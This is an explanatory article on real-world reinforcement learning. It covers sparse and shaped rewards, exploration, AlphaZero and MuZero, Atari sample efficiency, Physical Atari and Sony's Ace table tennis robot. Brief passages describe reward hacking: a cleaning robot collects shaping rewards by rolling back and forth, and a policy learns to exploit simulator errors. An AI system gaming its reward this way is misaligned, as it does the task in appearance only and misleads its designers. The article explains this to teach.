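# Reinforcement learning outside simulation: learning from scratch, human-specified rewards and learning without rewards

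## What reinforcement learning needs: a reward, a place to practise and many attempts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings, receives a number (the reward) that rates how things are going, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards in future. In supervised learning, which is more common, people supply examples with the right answers. A reward only rates what the agent did, so the agent has to find better actions for itself.

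Reinforcement learning has produced programs that beat champions at board games and video games, mostly after vast amounts of practice in simulation. It has spread more slowly to physical machines, clinics and other settings where attempts take time and mistakes cause damage.

### Observation, action, reward

A cleaning robot in an office building has a low battery and must return to its charging dock. At each step, it receives an observation (camera image, battery level, wheel sensor readings) and chooses an action, such as turning left. It then receives a new observation and a reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward. For example, the designers could give the robot 1 when it docks and 0 at every other step. The robot's rule for choosing an action from what it observes is its policy, and learning means changing that policy.

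A turn taken now may pay off only much later, so the agent does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here t is the current step, each R is the reward at a later step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With γ at 0.9, docking on the tenth move gives a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Docking on the twentieth gives 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, so the quicker route scores higher although both end in the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical side of the subject, also interprets γ as the probability that the task continues after each step. The agent then looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten for a γ of 0.9 and a hundred for 0.99.

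A value function estimates the return that will follow from a given situation s if the agent keeps to its policy π:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, policy π]

The E stands for the average over everything that might happen. For a robot that already takes every turn correctly, the value is 1 when the dock is one move away, 0.9 at two moves and 0.81 at three. Each value equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the place the robot reaches, and learning algorithms use this relation to work backwards. After the first successful docking, the estimate rises for the spot beside the dock, then for the spot before that, and eventually for junctions at the far end of the building. The robot can then choose between left and right at a distant junction by comparing two estimates. But if the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the robot first docks, and until then they give it no reason to prefer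 one turn over another.

The agent has to explore, because if it always takes the action with the best estimate so far, it may never discover a better one. But it gains nothing from what it has learned if it only experiments. A simple compromise, called ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the best estimate, but takes a random one with a small probability ε (epsilon).

The difficulty of exploration depends heavily on how often the agent receives a reward. The reward for docking is sparse because it comes only with the final outcome. A shaped reward also gives credit for steps on the way, such as 0.1 for every metre closer to the dock. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) compares three versions of a navigation task in which the agent reaches the goal only if it makes no detour. When the only reward is at the goal, the number of samples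 that ε-greedy needs grows like Aᴴ, where A is the number of actions at each step and H is the number of steps. When there are also rewards along the shortest path, ε-greedy does well. In the third version, the extra rewards distract the agent, and the number of samples needed is exponential again.

The cleaning robot could easily run into that third case. A reward for straight-line closeness to the dock may leave it pressed against a wall with the dock on the other side. If the designers reward each metre gained and forget to penalise each metre lost, the robot can collect rewards all night by rolling back and forth. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. Shaping reduces the number of attempts needed, but people have to put more of their own knowledge into the reward, and any error in that knowledge goes in too.

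### Where the agent starts and where its goal comes from

A system learns "from scratch" if it starts with no demonstrations, no pre-trained model and no earlier experience of the task. Its reward, which sets the goal, is "human-specified" if people wrote it as a formula, gave it as labels or supplied it through their ratings. People often confuse these two descriptions.

A system can learn from scratch and still have a reward that people specified. A cleaning robot that begins with random turns learns from scratch, but its designers chose the goal of docking. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, also began with random play, but its programmers told it what counts as a win. Conversely, engineers could start the robot off by having it copy 500 trips that a person steered, then let it practise on a reward it computes for itself, such as one for entering corridors it has not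 seen. That robot would not be learning from scratch, and nobody would have given it a task, so it might come to know the building thoroughly without ever docking. When a developer announces that a system learned "without human knowledge", this may be true only of how it started, because people may still have chosen its goal.

Even when a robot learns from scratch, people still choose its sensors and available actions, decide when an attempt is over, and carry the robot back to the start for the next one.

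Four questions bring out these differences, for a board game as much as for a hospital ward:

1. What did the agent have at the start: nothing, demonstrations, a pre-trained model, records of earlier operation?
2. Where did the reward come from: a formula, a check against known answers, people's ratings, the agent's own calculations?
3. Where did it practise: in a simulator, on the real machine, on real people, or only on recorded data with no new attempts (offline reinforcement learning)?
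4. How much experience did it need, in attempts and in hours?

These requirements affect one another. Starting with demonstrations reduces the number of attempts needed. A fast simulator runs attempts so quickly that their number hardly matters, which is why a method that works very well in a game can fail on a factory floor.

### Twenty correct turns in a row

Suppose the route to the dock passes 20 junctions, and at each one the robot can turn left or right. A wrong turn ends the attempt, and only docking earns a reward. A robot that turns at random gets all 20 right with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Theorists call this set-up the chain or the combination lock. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) gives a chance of about one in a million that uniformly random exploration reaches the reward in a 20-step lock.

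At one attempt a minute, day and night, 1,048,576 attempts take two years. A simulator that runs 10,000 attempts a second finishes them in 105 seconds. Both figures are averages, and the chance that the robot has docked at least once by then is about 63%. Raising that to 95% takes three times as long, or six years in the building and a little over five minutes in the simulator.

The simulator is 600,000 times faster however many junctions there are, but each added junction doubles the work. The simulated robot needs about 30 hours on average with 30 junctions and three and a half years with 40. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) derives the same exponential growth for a chain. It argues that this toy problem represents sparse-reward tasks well because its returns at the start of learning are distributed much like those in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game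 known to be hard to explore.

The one-in-a-million figure applies only to blind guessing, however. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) limits the claim to learners that do not adapt how they explore, which have to guess every step of the lock correctly in a single attempt. A robot that recorded which turn ended each attempt, and always headed for junctions it had not yet passed, would fail at most once per junction and dock by its twenty-first attempt. Intermediate rewards help almost as much. With a small reward after every fourth junction, each stretch takes 16 random attempts on average and the five stretches take about 80, provided the robot repeats the turns it has already learned without error.

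Real corridors are messier than that, because people and closed doors change what a turn leads to, and a camera image does not always show which junction the robot has reached. In the experiments of *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, a standard algorithm with an added bonus for novelty reached reasonable performance on a lock with randomness built in, but only when it had enough episodes. Clever exploration greatly reduces the number of attempts needed, but seldom to a number that one physical robot can make in an afternoon.

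An agent can practise in a simulator only if somebody can build one, and for many real systems nobody can, according to Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. A data centre's cooling plant is too complex to model properly, and a robot arm that assembles arbitrary objects meets too many different ones for anyone to model each. Gazi and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning tends to succeed where the agent can interact at length with its target environment or a faithful copy, and where that environment stays much the same. Their example is a program that beat champion human drivers at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing simulator. The program trained in the same software it later raced in, and its policy was fixed when it raced.

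### Nine obstacles outside the simulator

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, then at Google Brain and DeepMind, listed nine difficulties that limit reinforcement learning in real products. *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2021) kept the nine, reordered them and added experiments. The table follows the 2021 order and compares each difficulty with the 2026 survey.

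| Challenge | An example from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues | Still an obstacle for Gazi and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Few samples from the live system | Some systems allow one decision an hour, or one every few months | Yes, one of their two main challenges |
| Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | A treatment's effect may appear months later | Yes, for rewards |
| Very many possible observations and actions | A recommender chooses among millions of items | In part, as a drain on scarce data |
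| Constraints the system must not break | Dosage limits, joint speeds | Yes, as limits on experimenting with people |
| Hidden or changing conditions | What a user is thinking | Yes, and change is their other main challenge |
| Unclear or competing aims | Speed against energy use and wear | In part: aims shift between deployments |
| Fast response | Recommendations within milliseconds | Not among their obstacles |
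| Learning from fixed logs | Records left by an earlier controller | Yes, because logs cover only some situations |
| Policies that operators can understand | Doctors need to know what a treatment plan aims at | Not as a separate obstacle |

Gazi and colleagues cover only systems that interact with people, such as health apps and tutoring programs, where a decision can usually wait a second or two. So the blanks in the last column do not mean that anyone has solved those problems.

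Several of the nine problems make each other worse. A live system has no separate practice mode, so the agent must behave acceptably while it is still learning, and cautious behaviour produces data about only a small part of what could happen. Logs have the same gap because operators avoid dangerous situations, which leaves few examples of what the agent must learn to avoid. One standard formulation keeps the limits separate from the reward. It maximises the expected return R(π), subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for every constraint k, where Cₖ(π) is the accumulated amount of something unwanted under policy π and Vₖ is the most that people will tolerate. For the cleaning robot, Cₖ might be the number of collisions per trip. Someone still has to think of each constraint and set its limit, and operators often take their constraints so much for granted that they never write them down.

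The reward is also hard to specify. In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observed that the owners of a system often have no clear idea what they want to optimise. They pick one measure, the agent improves it, and they then discover that they also cared about others. Much of the work of deploying a system therefore goes into formulating the reward. Average performance can also mislead, because a factory controller has to work on every robot in the building.

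In 2021 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested the effect of these obstacles by adding them artificially to simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and making a humanoid walk. They trained two leading algorithms of the time, with 30,000 episodes per run. When they combined several obstacles, both algorithms failed quickly, even at mild settings. Because the tests used a physics simulator and algorithms that are now old, they are better evidence that the obstacles compound than of how a current system would perform on a real machine. A later set of test problems produced less discouraging results. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) complain that the field's benchmarks still tend to leave out large state and action spaces, changing conditions and partial observability. Yet on their own more realistic tasks, standard algorithms were competitive with hand-written rules.

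The 2026 survey follows HeartSteps, a phone-based program that encourages people to walk more, through four rounds of use. At each decision point, the program takes in information such as the time of day, location, weather and recent activity, and either sends a walking suggestion or sends nothing. Experience is scarce because people who get too many messages stop responding or drop out. No learning algorithm ran in the first round. The phone chose at random, with a 60–40 split, whether to send a suggestion, so that the researchers could measure how a suggestion affected the number of steps in the following 30 minutes.

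In the second round, a reinforcement learning algorithm made the choice, and the participants had mildly raised blood pressure, whereas those in the first were healthy, sedentary adults. The designers used the first round's data to set the algorithm's initial assumptions. Its reward was the logarithm of the next half hour's step count plus an estimate, also from the first round, of the benefit still to come. Learning those longer-term effects separately for each participant would have meant fitting a complicated model to a few noisy observations. Using the earlier data introduced some bias because the two groups differed, but the designers accepted this to make the decisions steadier. They also kept some randomness in every choice so that the next team would have usable data, though this probably meant that participants walked slightly less. Over the four rounds, the researchers have removed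 messages that did not work, added sensors, moved to new groups of patients and changed the reward itself, and are now preparing a fifth.

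## Games learned from nothing: AlphaZero and Atari

A learning algorithm can get far more experience from a board game than from a health program such as HeartSteps. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in three days, starting with random moves and using no human games. It then won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

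### Search, play, train

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that takes in the current position and the moves leading up to it. It produces a probability p for every possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. So p is a policy and v is a value function. The network's weights start out random, which makes both outputs useless at first. They improve as the program repeats a cycle:

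1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates its averages for every move along the line.
2. The program picks a move, favouring those that the simulations visited most often. It plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
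3. The program trains the network on positions from recent games, so that p moves towards the search's visit counts and v towards the actual result.

This kind of search is called Monte Carlo tree search. At each branch, a simulation takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, and U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. Because U shrinks as visits accumulate, most simulations follow moves that look good, but some try moves that have had few visits. Suppose move A has a P of 0.6, nine visits and a Q of 0.10, while move B has a P of 0.3, no visits and a Q of 0. If the constant of proportionality is 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 and B scores 0.30, so the next simulation tries B.

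Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result for the player to move (1 or −1), π is each move's share of the visits, and θ stands for the network's weights, which the last term keeps small. If the network rated a position at 0.4 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. If a move received 70% of the visits and the network had given it a probability of 20%, training raises that probability.

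The cycle works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. This gives the network a slightly stronger player to imitate, and each improvement in the network strengthens the next search. In a larger version, which played 29 million games in 40 days, the network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. (A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games.) This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used much the same algorithm but also learned from human games, and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

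Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero played better within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. It was late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

AlphaZero extends the same method to chess and shogi, without the tricks that exploit the symmetry of a Go board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 specialised chips, or about 1,360 games a second. It also played 24 million games of shogi and 21 million of Go. A professional who played five games a day would need 11,500 years to play 21 million,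 according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports AlphaZero's final match results. Against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the other 839. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo. In Go, after a longer training run of 13 days, it won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

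### What the rules of a game provide

AlphaZero learned from scratch, but its programmers gave it a perfect simulator of each game. Its search uses the game's rules to work out the position after each imagined move, to tell whether the game has ended and to score it. The search can also return to the current position hundreds of times before choosing a move, without affecting the actual game, whereas a robot arm that drops a glass cannot go back and try a different grip.

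The reward is equally convenient, because the real aim in Go is to win, and a few lines of code can check who won. Many real systems must instead use a surrogate reward, a measurable stand-in for an aim that nobody can compute during training.

Self-play also makes sparse rewards much less of a problem. The cleaning robot at its 20 junctions could fail a million times before it received any reward. A game of Go always has a winner, so even two random players produce one success per game. As the program improves, its opponent improves equally, so the results stay informative.

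MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, searches without being given the rules of the game (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). AlphaZero's search uses the rules to compute the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaces all three uses with a world model, which learns to predict what will happen after an action. It converts the board into an internal state, a long list of numbers. From that state and a possible move, it predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward, and from each state it predicts a policy and a value. Training compares these predictions with what happened over five real moves. The internal state does not have to resemble a board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

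MuZero planned without being given the rules of the game, yet it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. People still provided the reward (−1, 0 or 1 at the end of a board game), and the program received a list of legal moves for the actual position. It also needed to play millions of games in software that enforced the real rules and reported the result.

### Atari: from 38 days of play to two hours

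Because MuZero learns its own model, it can also play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image alone. These games have been a standard test since DeepMind's DQN agent learned dozens of them in the 2010s. The reward is the score, which the games' designers specified decades ago, and most games award points often.

DQN used 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. MuZero's best results took 20 billion frames, more than ten years of play. A second version of MuZero, which repeatedly re-analysed old games with the latest network, used 200 million.

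Researchers compare agents across games with the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points and the human tester 30.5, according to the reference values in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). An agent that scores 16.1 is halfway between the two, so it is at 50%. A few easy games produce very large percentages that inflate the mean. Many papers therefore also report the median or the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of all runs.

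The Atari 100k test allows only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, which gives 111 minutes of play per game. The professional human tester whose scores count as 100% practised for roughly as long before those scores were recorded.

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues built on MuZero, was the first agent to exceed the human median on this test. MuZero learns a poor world model from so little data because rewards, values and policies carry little information about what happens on the screen. EfficientZero also trains the model to predict its own internal representation of the next screen, which consists of at least several hundred numbers. It predicts the total reward over several steps because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easy to predict that a motionless paddle will miss the ball but hard to predict on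 which frame the point will be lost. Finally, EfficientZero uses the current model to correct value estimates based on old moves, since those moves came from a weaker policy.

BBF, introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar level without tree search or planning with a world model. It uses a much larger network than DQN's and learns far more from each experience, making eight updates per action where DQN makes one every four actions. A network updated this often tends to overfit its earliest experiences, so BBF resets its network every 40,000 updates. Each reset returns the last layers to random values and moves the earlier layers halfway towards new random values, and BBF then relearns from its stored experience.

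After each reset, BBF also changes how it estimates returns. At first it adds up ten steps of actual rewards before relying on its own value estimate, and it gradually shortens this to three. Using ten steps is quick but less accurate in the long run. γ also rises from 0.97 to 0.997, which extends the agent's horizon from about 33 steps to about 333. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as the most important ingredient and the frequent updates second.

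Later work has brought smaller gains. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) listed EfficientZero V2, which also runs a tree search at every step, as the record holder. Other agents, such as DreamerV3 and the one in *DyMoDreamer* (2025), learn a world model but do not search with it. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox averaged the value estimates of five BBF networks to reduce their errors. This raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96%, whereas making one BBF network about five times larger lowered it to 72%. Their budget limited them to two updates per action, so the results below include both BBF at that setting and full BBF, whose figures come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

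| Agent | Play per game | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 38 days | 220% | 96% | – |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 2 hours | 194% | 109% | – |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 2 hours | 125% | 49% | – |
| BBF (2023), 8 updates per action | 2 hours | 225% | 92% | 104.5% |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | 2 hours | 157% | 71% | – |
| BBF, 2 updates per action | 2 hours | – | – | 84% |
| Five averaged BBF networks (2026), 2 updates per action | 2 hours | – | – | 96% |

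EfficientZero thus did about as well as DQN with a five-hundredth of the experience. Much of this large gain in sample efficiency comes from doing more computation per frame. BBF needs about six hours on a graphics processor to learn from less than two hours of play, and the five-network version needs eight times as much computation as BBF at the same setting. This is no obstacle in an emulator, because the game can be paused while the computation runs.

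"Human-level" also needs qualification. BBF beats the human tester in only 12 of the 26 games, and the tester scored far below the best human players. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the average human world record at 123,000% on the same scale. The 26 games leave out those that are hardest to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but exploration is still difficult in Freeway. The player gets a point only for crossing a whole road, which random play almost never achieves within the allowance, and DreamerV3 scored zero. DyMoDreamer scored 6.4 points, against 30 for the human, after its designers switched to a fixed rate of random exploration for this game.

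### What people already know when they start

A person who practises a game for two hours is better prepared than an agent that practises for the same time, because the person has already spent decades among objects, ladders and things that fall. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by redesigning games so that players could not use it.

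Researchers built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then made versions that looked different but had the same structure and shortest solution. A different group of 120 online participants played each version, with no information about the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
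| Plain coloured blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
| Textures hide which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 minutes |
| As above, and platforms and ladders no longer look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All of this visual knowledge removed | 20 minutes |

With all the visual cues gone, people took 20 minutes on average, 11 times as long as in the original game, and died about 40 times, compared with 3.3 deaths in the original. Their movements became almost random. Many gave up even though the researchers more than doubled the pay, so the average time may understate the difficulty.

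People managed fairly well without knowing that a key opens a door, but they did much worse when they could not tell that something was an object or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike. Infants acquire these general expectations earliest.

Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for the agents of the time. The agent needed about 4 million actions, and hiding the meanings, the objects or the climbable surfaces made no significant difference. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because it used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image. The agent supposedly started from nothing, but its design included an assumption about visual similarity. DQN, EfficientZero and BBF also use convolutional networks.

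Comparing practice times therefore mixes up how quickly a learner learns with how much it already knows. If an agent needs 38 days and a person two hours, part of the difference comes from the person's earlier life, but it is hard to say how much. People in a simpler version of the experiment made about 3,000 key inputs a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes of play would take roughly 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the 4 million the agent used on an easier game. But even in the hardest version, people could still rely on gravity, familiar arrow keys and the knowledge that games have goals. The comparison also dates from 2018, before EfficientZero and BBF.

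Prior knowledge can also mislead. Another small game showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. People walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Atari with a camera and a joystick

Atari emulators pause between frames until the agent has chosen its action. Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company, has built a version of the test that keeps running while the agent chooses, as the physical world does. As a reality check for people who expect human-level robots soon, Carmack has suggested asking a dancing humanoid robot to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game (quoted in Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*).

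Keen's own system is an easier version of that challenge. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built the "Robotroller" by mounting an ordinary Atari joystick in a frame with three small motors. A camera points at a five-inch screen, and a desktop computer runs the agent. A small computer running the standard Atari emulator replaces the console. The whole system costs less than $1,000.

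The agent must also get its reward through the camera. The screen displays square barcodes next to the game that indicate a reward of 1, −1 or 0. Another code changes after every non-zero reward, so that the agent can count two in quick succession. Four more mark the corners of the game, so the software can crop the picture correctly if the camera moves. Few tasks outside a laboratory will display the reward in a form that a machine can read so easily.

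About 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time the network takes to choose an action, and the game advances ten frames in that time. The agent therefore sends each action as soon as it is chosen and learns before the next image arrives. It also receives a running summary of its recent actions, and it averages successive camera images to reduce noise. It has no time to reuse data as heavily as BBF does, and updates its network once for every two decisions.

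During development, the machinery's screws came loose and its plastic gears wore out. The joystick, which human players use for years, also wore out because the motors jerked it too hard. The team fitted metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that briefly cuts a motor's power when its current rises too high, whatever action the agent has chosen.

With these fixes, the agent practised six games in four or five runs per game, each lasting five and a half hours. It improved at all six, and the 145 hours of play needed no human intervention. Its skill is harder to judge because the paper reports average reward per time step, which does not convert directly into the Atari 100k scores. In Pong, the agent lost more points than it won over each full run, including its clumsy early play.

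The most useful result came when Javed and colleagues took policies with six hours of practice and tested them on a second Robotroller of the same design. All six policies did worse than on the robot they had learned on. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In two games, the team let the agent keep learning on the new robot, and its play improved again. The team has not yet tested policies trained in a simulator for hundreds of millions of frames, where the mismatch with the real machine could be even larger.

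## A table tennis robot trained in simulation: Sony's Ace

Ace, a table tennis robot from the research company Sony AI, learned its strokes in a simulator and then played them on a real table with no further training. This approach, called sim-to-real transfer, lets a robot train quickly and easily, as AlphaZero did, provided that the simulated ball and arm behave enough like the real ones. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues presented Ace in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Nature, April 2026).

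Table tennis leaves little room for a mismatch between simulation and reality. The ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second and spin more than 160 times a second, according to the project's web page, Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, and the spin bends its flight and changes its bounce. Ace hits the ball with an arm that has eight joints, two sliding and six rotating. Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, and three event-based sensors, which register only changes in brightness, measure its spin. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts the total delay between sensing and moving at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite player. At 20 metres a second, the ball travels 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table, during the player's. So some of Ace's strength comes from its cameras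 and motors rather than from what it learned.

### Training on single shots

In each simulated attempt, the robot tries to return one ball. The attempts start from situations recorded in human play, so the robot practises on the kinds of ball that people hit, but it has to work out the strokes for itself. The reward depends on how good the shot is, not on who would have won the point.

The rally policy in the Nature paper trained on single shots, with no opponent to hit the ball back, although some descriptions of the training suggest self-play. Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, has said that the robot "plays against itself to improve", and Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* also mentions self-play.

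The learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, trains two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic is a value function that rates individual actions, and training moves the actor towards those with high ratings. "Soft" refers to a bonus for variety. The algorithm maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (Rₜ₊₁ + αH(π(·|Sₜ)))]

where H, the entropy, measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, and α sets how much that spread is worth. Suppose two strokes earn rewards of 1 and 0.9, and α is 0.1. The best policy then plays the better stroke about 73% of the time. If the weaker stroke earned only 0.5, the better one would get 99%. The robot therefore keeps experimenting among strokes that are nearly as good as each other and drops the clearly bad ones.

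In the simulator, the critic receives the ball's true state, while the policy receives only noisy readings like those from the real cameras. Because the critic is used only during training and never runs on the real robot, it can depend on information that no camera provides. The true state makes the critic's estimates more accurate. If a sensor error made a good stroke miss, a critic with the same faulty reading would undervalue the stroke.

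The policy still has to handle the noise, and it learned to combine successive readings and anticipate the ball's path without anyone programming it to. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, had seen a similar approach work in Sony's Gran Turismo racing program, but did not expect it to work on a physical machine until he saw the results.

A fast metal arm can also damage itself. Ace recalculates the arm's path every few tens of milliseconds, and a collision check keeps that path clear of the table and the arm's own parts. This check applies whatever the policy has learned, whereas a penalty in the reward would only make collisions less likely.

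### What reinforcement learning did not supply

Ace's serves, like its collision check, did not come from reinforcement learning. For the Nature matches, the team searched simulated serves for high speed and spin using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates found so far. The team then tried the promising serves on the real robot and discarded those that failed. Sony AI (2026) reported that, against the elite players, Ace won 16 points directly from its serve and its opponents won eight.

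Ace's tactics were also mostly not learned. For each shot, a separate part of the system samples a skill for the policy to carry out. The version described in Nature sampled from a bank of networks. A later version uses one network with nine skills, which combine three directions (left, middle, right) with three kinds of spin (backspin, topspin or no set spin). Sampling makes Ace's shots harder to predict, but it doesn't plan how to win the point. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, says that most of the reinforcement learning went into skill and that tactics and strategy have room for improvement.

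### Matches against elite and professional players

In April 2025, Ace won three of its five matches against elite players, who had more than ten years' experience and trained an average of 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals from the Japanese league but won one game, according to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026). Ace returned more than 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians (about 72 revolutions) a second, which is less than half the highest spin in the professional game.

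In December 2025, Ace beat two more elite players and one of two professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores of nine sessions against eight players with current or recent world rankings. Each match was best of three games.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (women's) | 195 | 17 February | 3 of 3 | No |
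| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 26 February | 3 of 4 | No |
| Ono (men's) | 296 | 4 March | 0 of 3 | No |
| Shiomi (women's) | 32 | 18 March | 2 of 2 | No |
| Okano (men's) | 179 | 18 March | 2 of 2 | No |
| Kihara (women's) | 13 | 25 March | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Ryuzaki (men's) | 99 | 25 March | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Igarashi (men's) | 211 | 25 March | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Hirano (women's) | 5 | 21 April | 2 of 2 | Yes |

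Ace won 17 of the 24 matches, including seven of the ten that had outside umpires. It won 13 of 14 against women but only four of ten against men. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist in the team event, guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power might break through its defence.

All eight players were new to Ace, which probably helped it. Hirano found it hard to play an opponent that never looks discouraged, and she could not predict where the ball would go because Ace stops moving before it hits. Ryuzaki lost the first match listed 11–3, 11–2 and won the next two, as expected of a player learning how the robot plays. But Igarashi's two matches showed the opposite pattern, and nobody has yet published a long series against one professional.

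It is also hard to say how much of the improvement since April 2025 came from learning. The team enlarged the policy to about 4.5 million weights and the critic to about 51.5 million, which substantially raised the reward in training. But the team also fitted stronger motors, removed more than four kilograms from the robot and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

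### Why the reward could not be winning

AlphaZero's programmers rewarded it for winning, but Dürr and colleagues could not do the same with Ace because they had no model of human opponents. To compute whether a shot wins the point, the simulator would have to predict how a person would read and return it. A second simulated Ace could return the ball, but it has a robot's reach, reactions and weaknesses, so a policy trained to beat it might learn the wrong lessons for playing people. This matters less in chess, where a winning position can be won whatever legal moves the opponent makes.

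The team therefore used a surrogate reward based on the shot itself. A good return usually helps to win the point, but not always. For example, a soft, short ball might be the best choice against a player standing far back, but the policy can't learn this from a reward that doesn't depend on the opponent.

A surrogate also needs revision when the robot meets situations that its designers did not have in mind. Against professionals, Ace had less time to react, so the team added a term that pays the robot for moving to a good hitting position early. It has roughly this form:

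extra reward ∝ dexterity × (time from bounce to hit) / (distance the base moves from bounce to hit)

Dexterity is how freely the arm can move at the moment of contact. With the same dexterity and timing, a robot whose base moves 10 centimetres after the bounce gets three times the reward of one whose base moves 30, which encourages it to start moving before the ball bounces. The term also rewards waiting longer after the bounce. The earlier policy tended to hit the ball sooner than people do, which Dürr disliked because it may limit the variety of its shots.

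The missing opponent also affects the practice data. The simulator can generate any number of shots, but it can't predict which ones a better player would choose. Although the policy never practised on the real robot, Sony AI added shots from the Nature matches and later sessions with professionals to its training set. Sony AI acknowledges that Ace has to play progressively stronger people to collect such shots.

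### The gap between the simulator and the table

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap, or reality gap. A policy that performs very well in the simulator can fail on the real robot because friction, delays or camera noise differ slightly. It can also learn to depend on an error in the simulator, since training rewards whatever works there.

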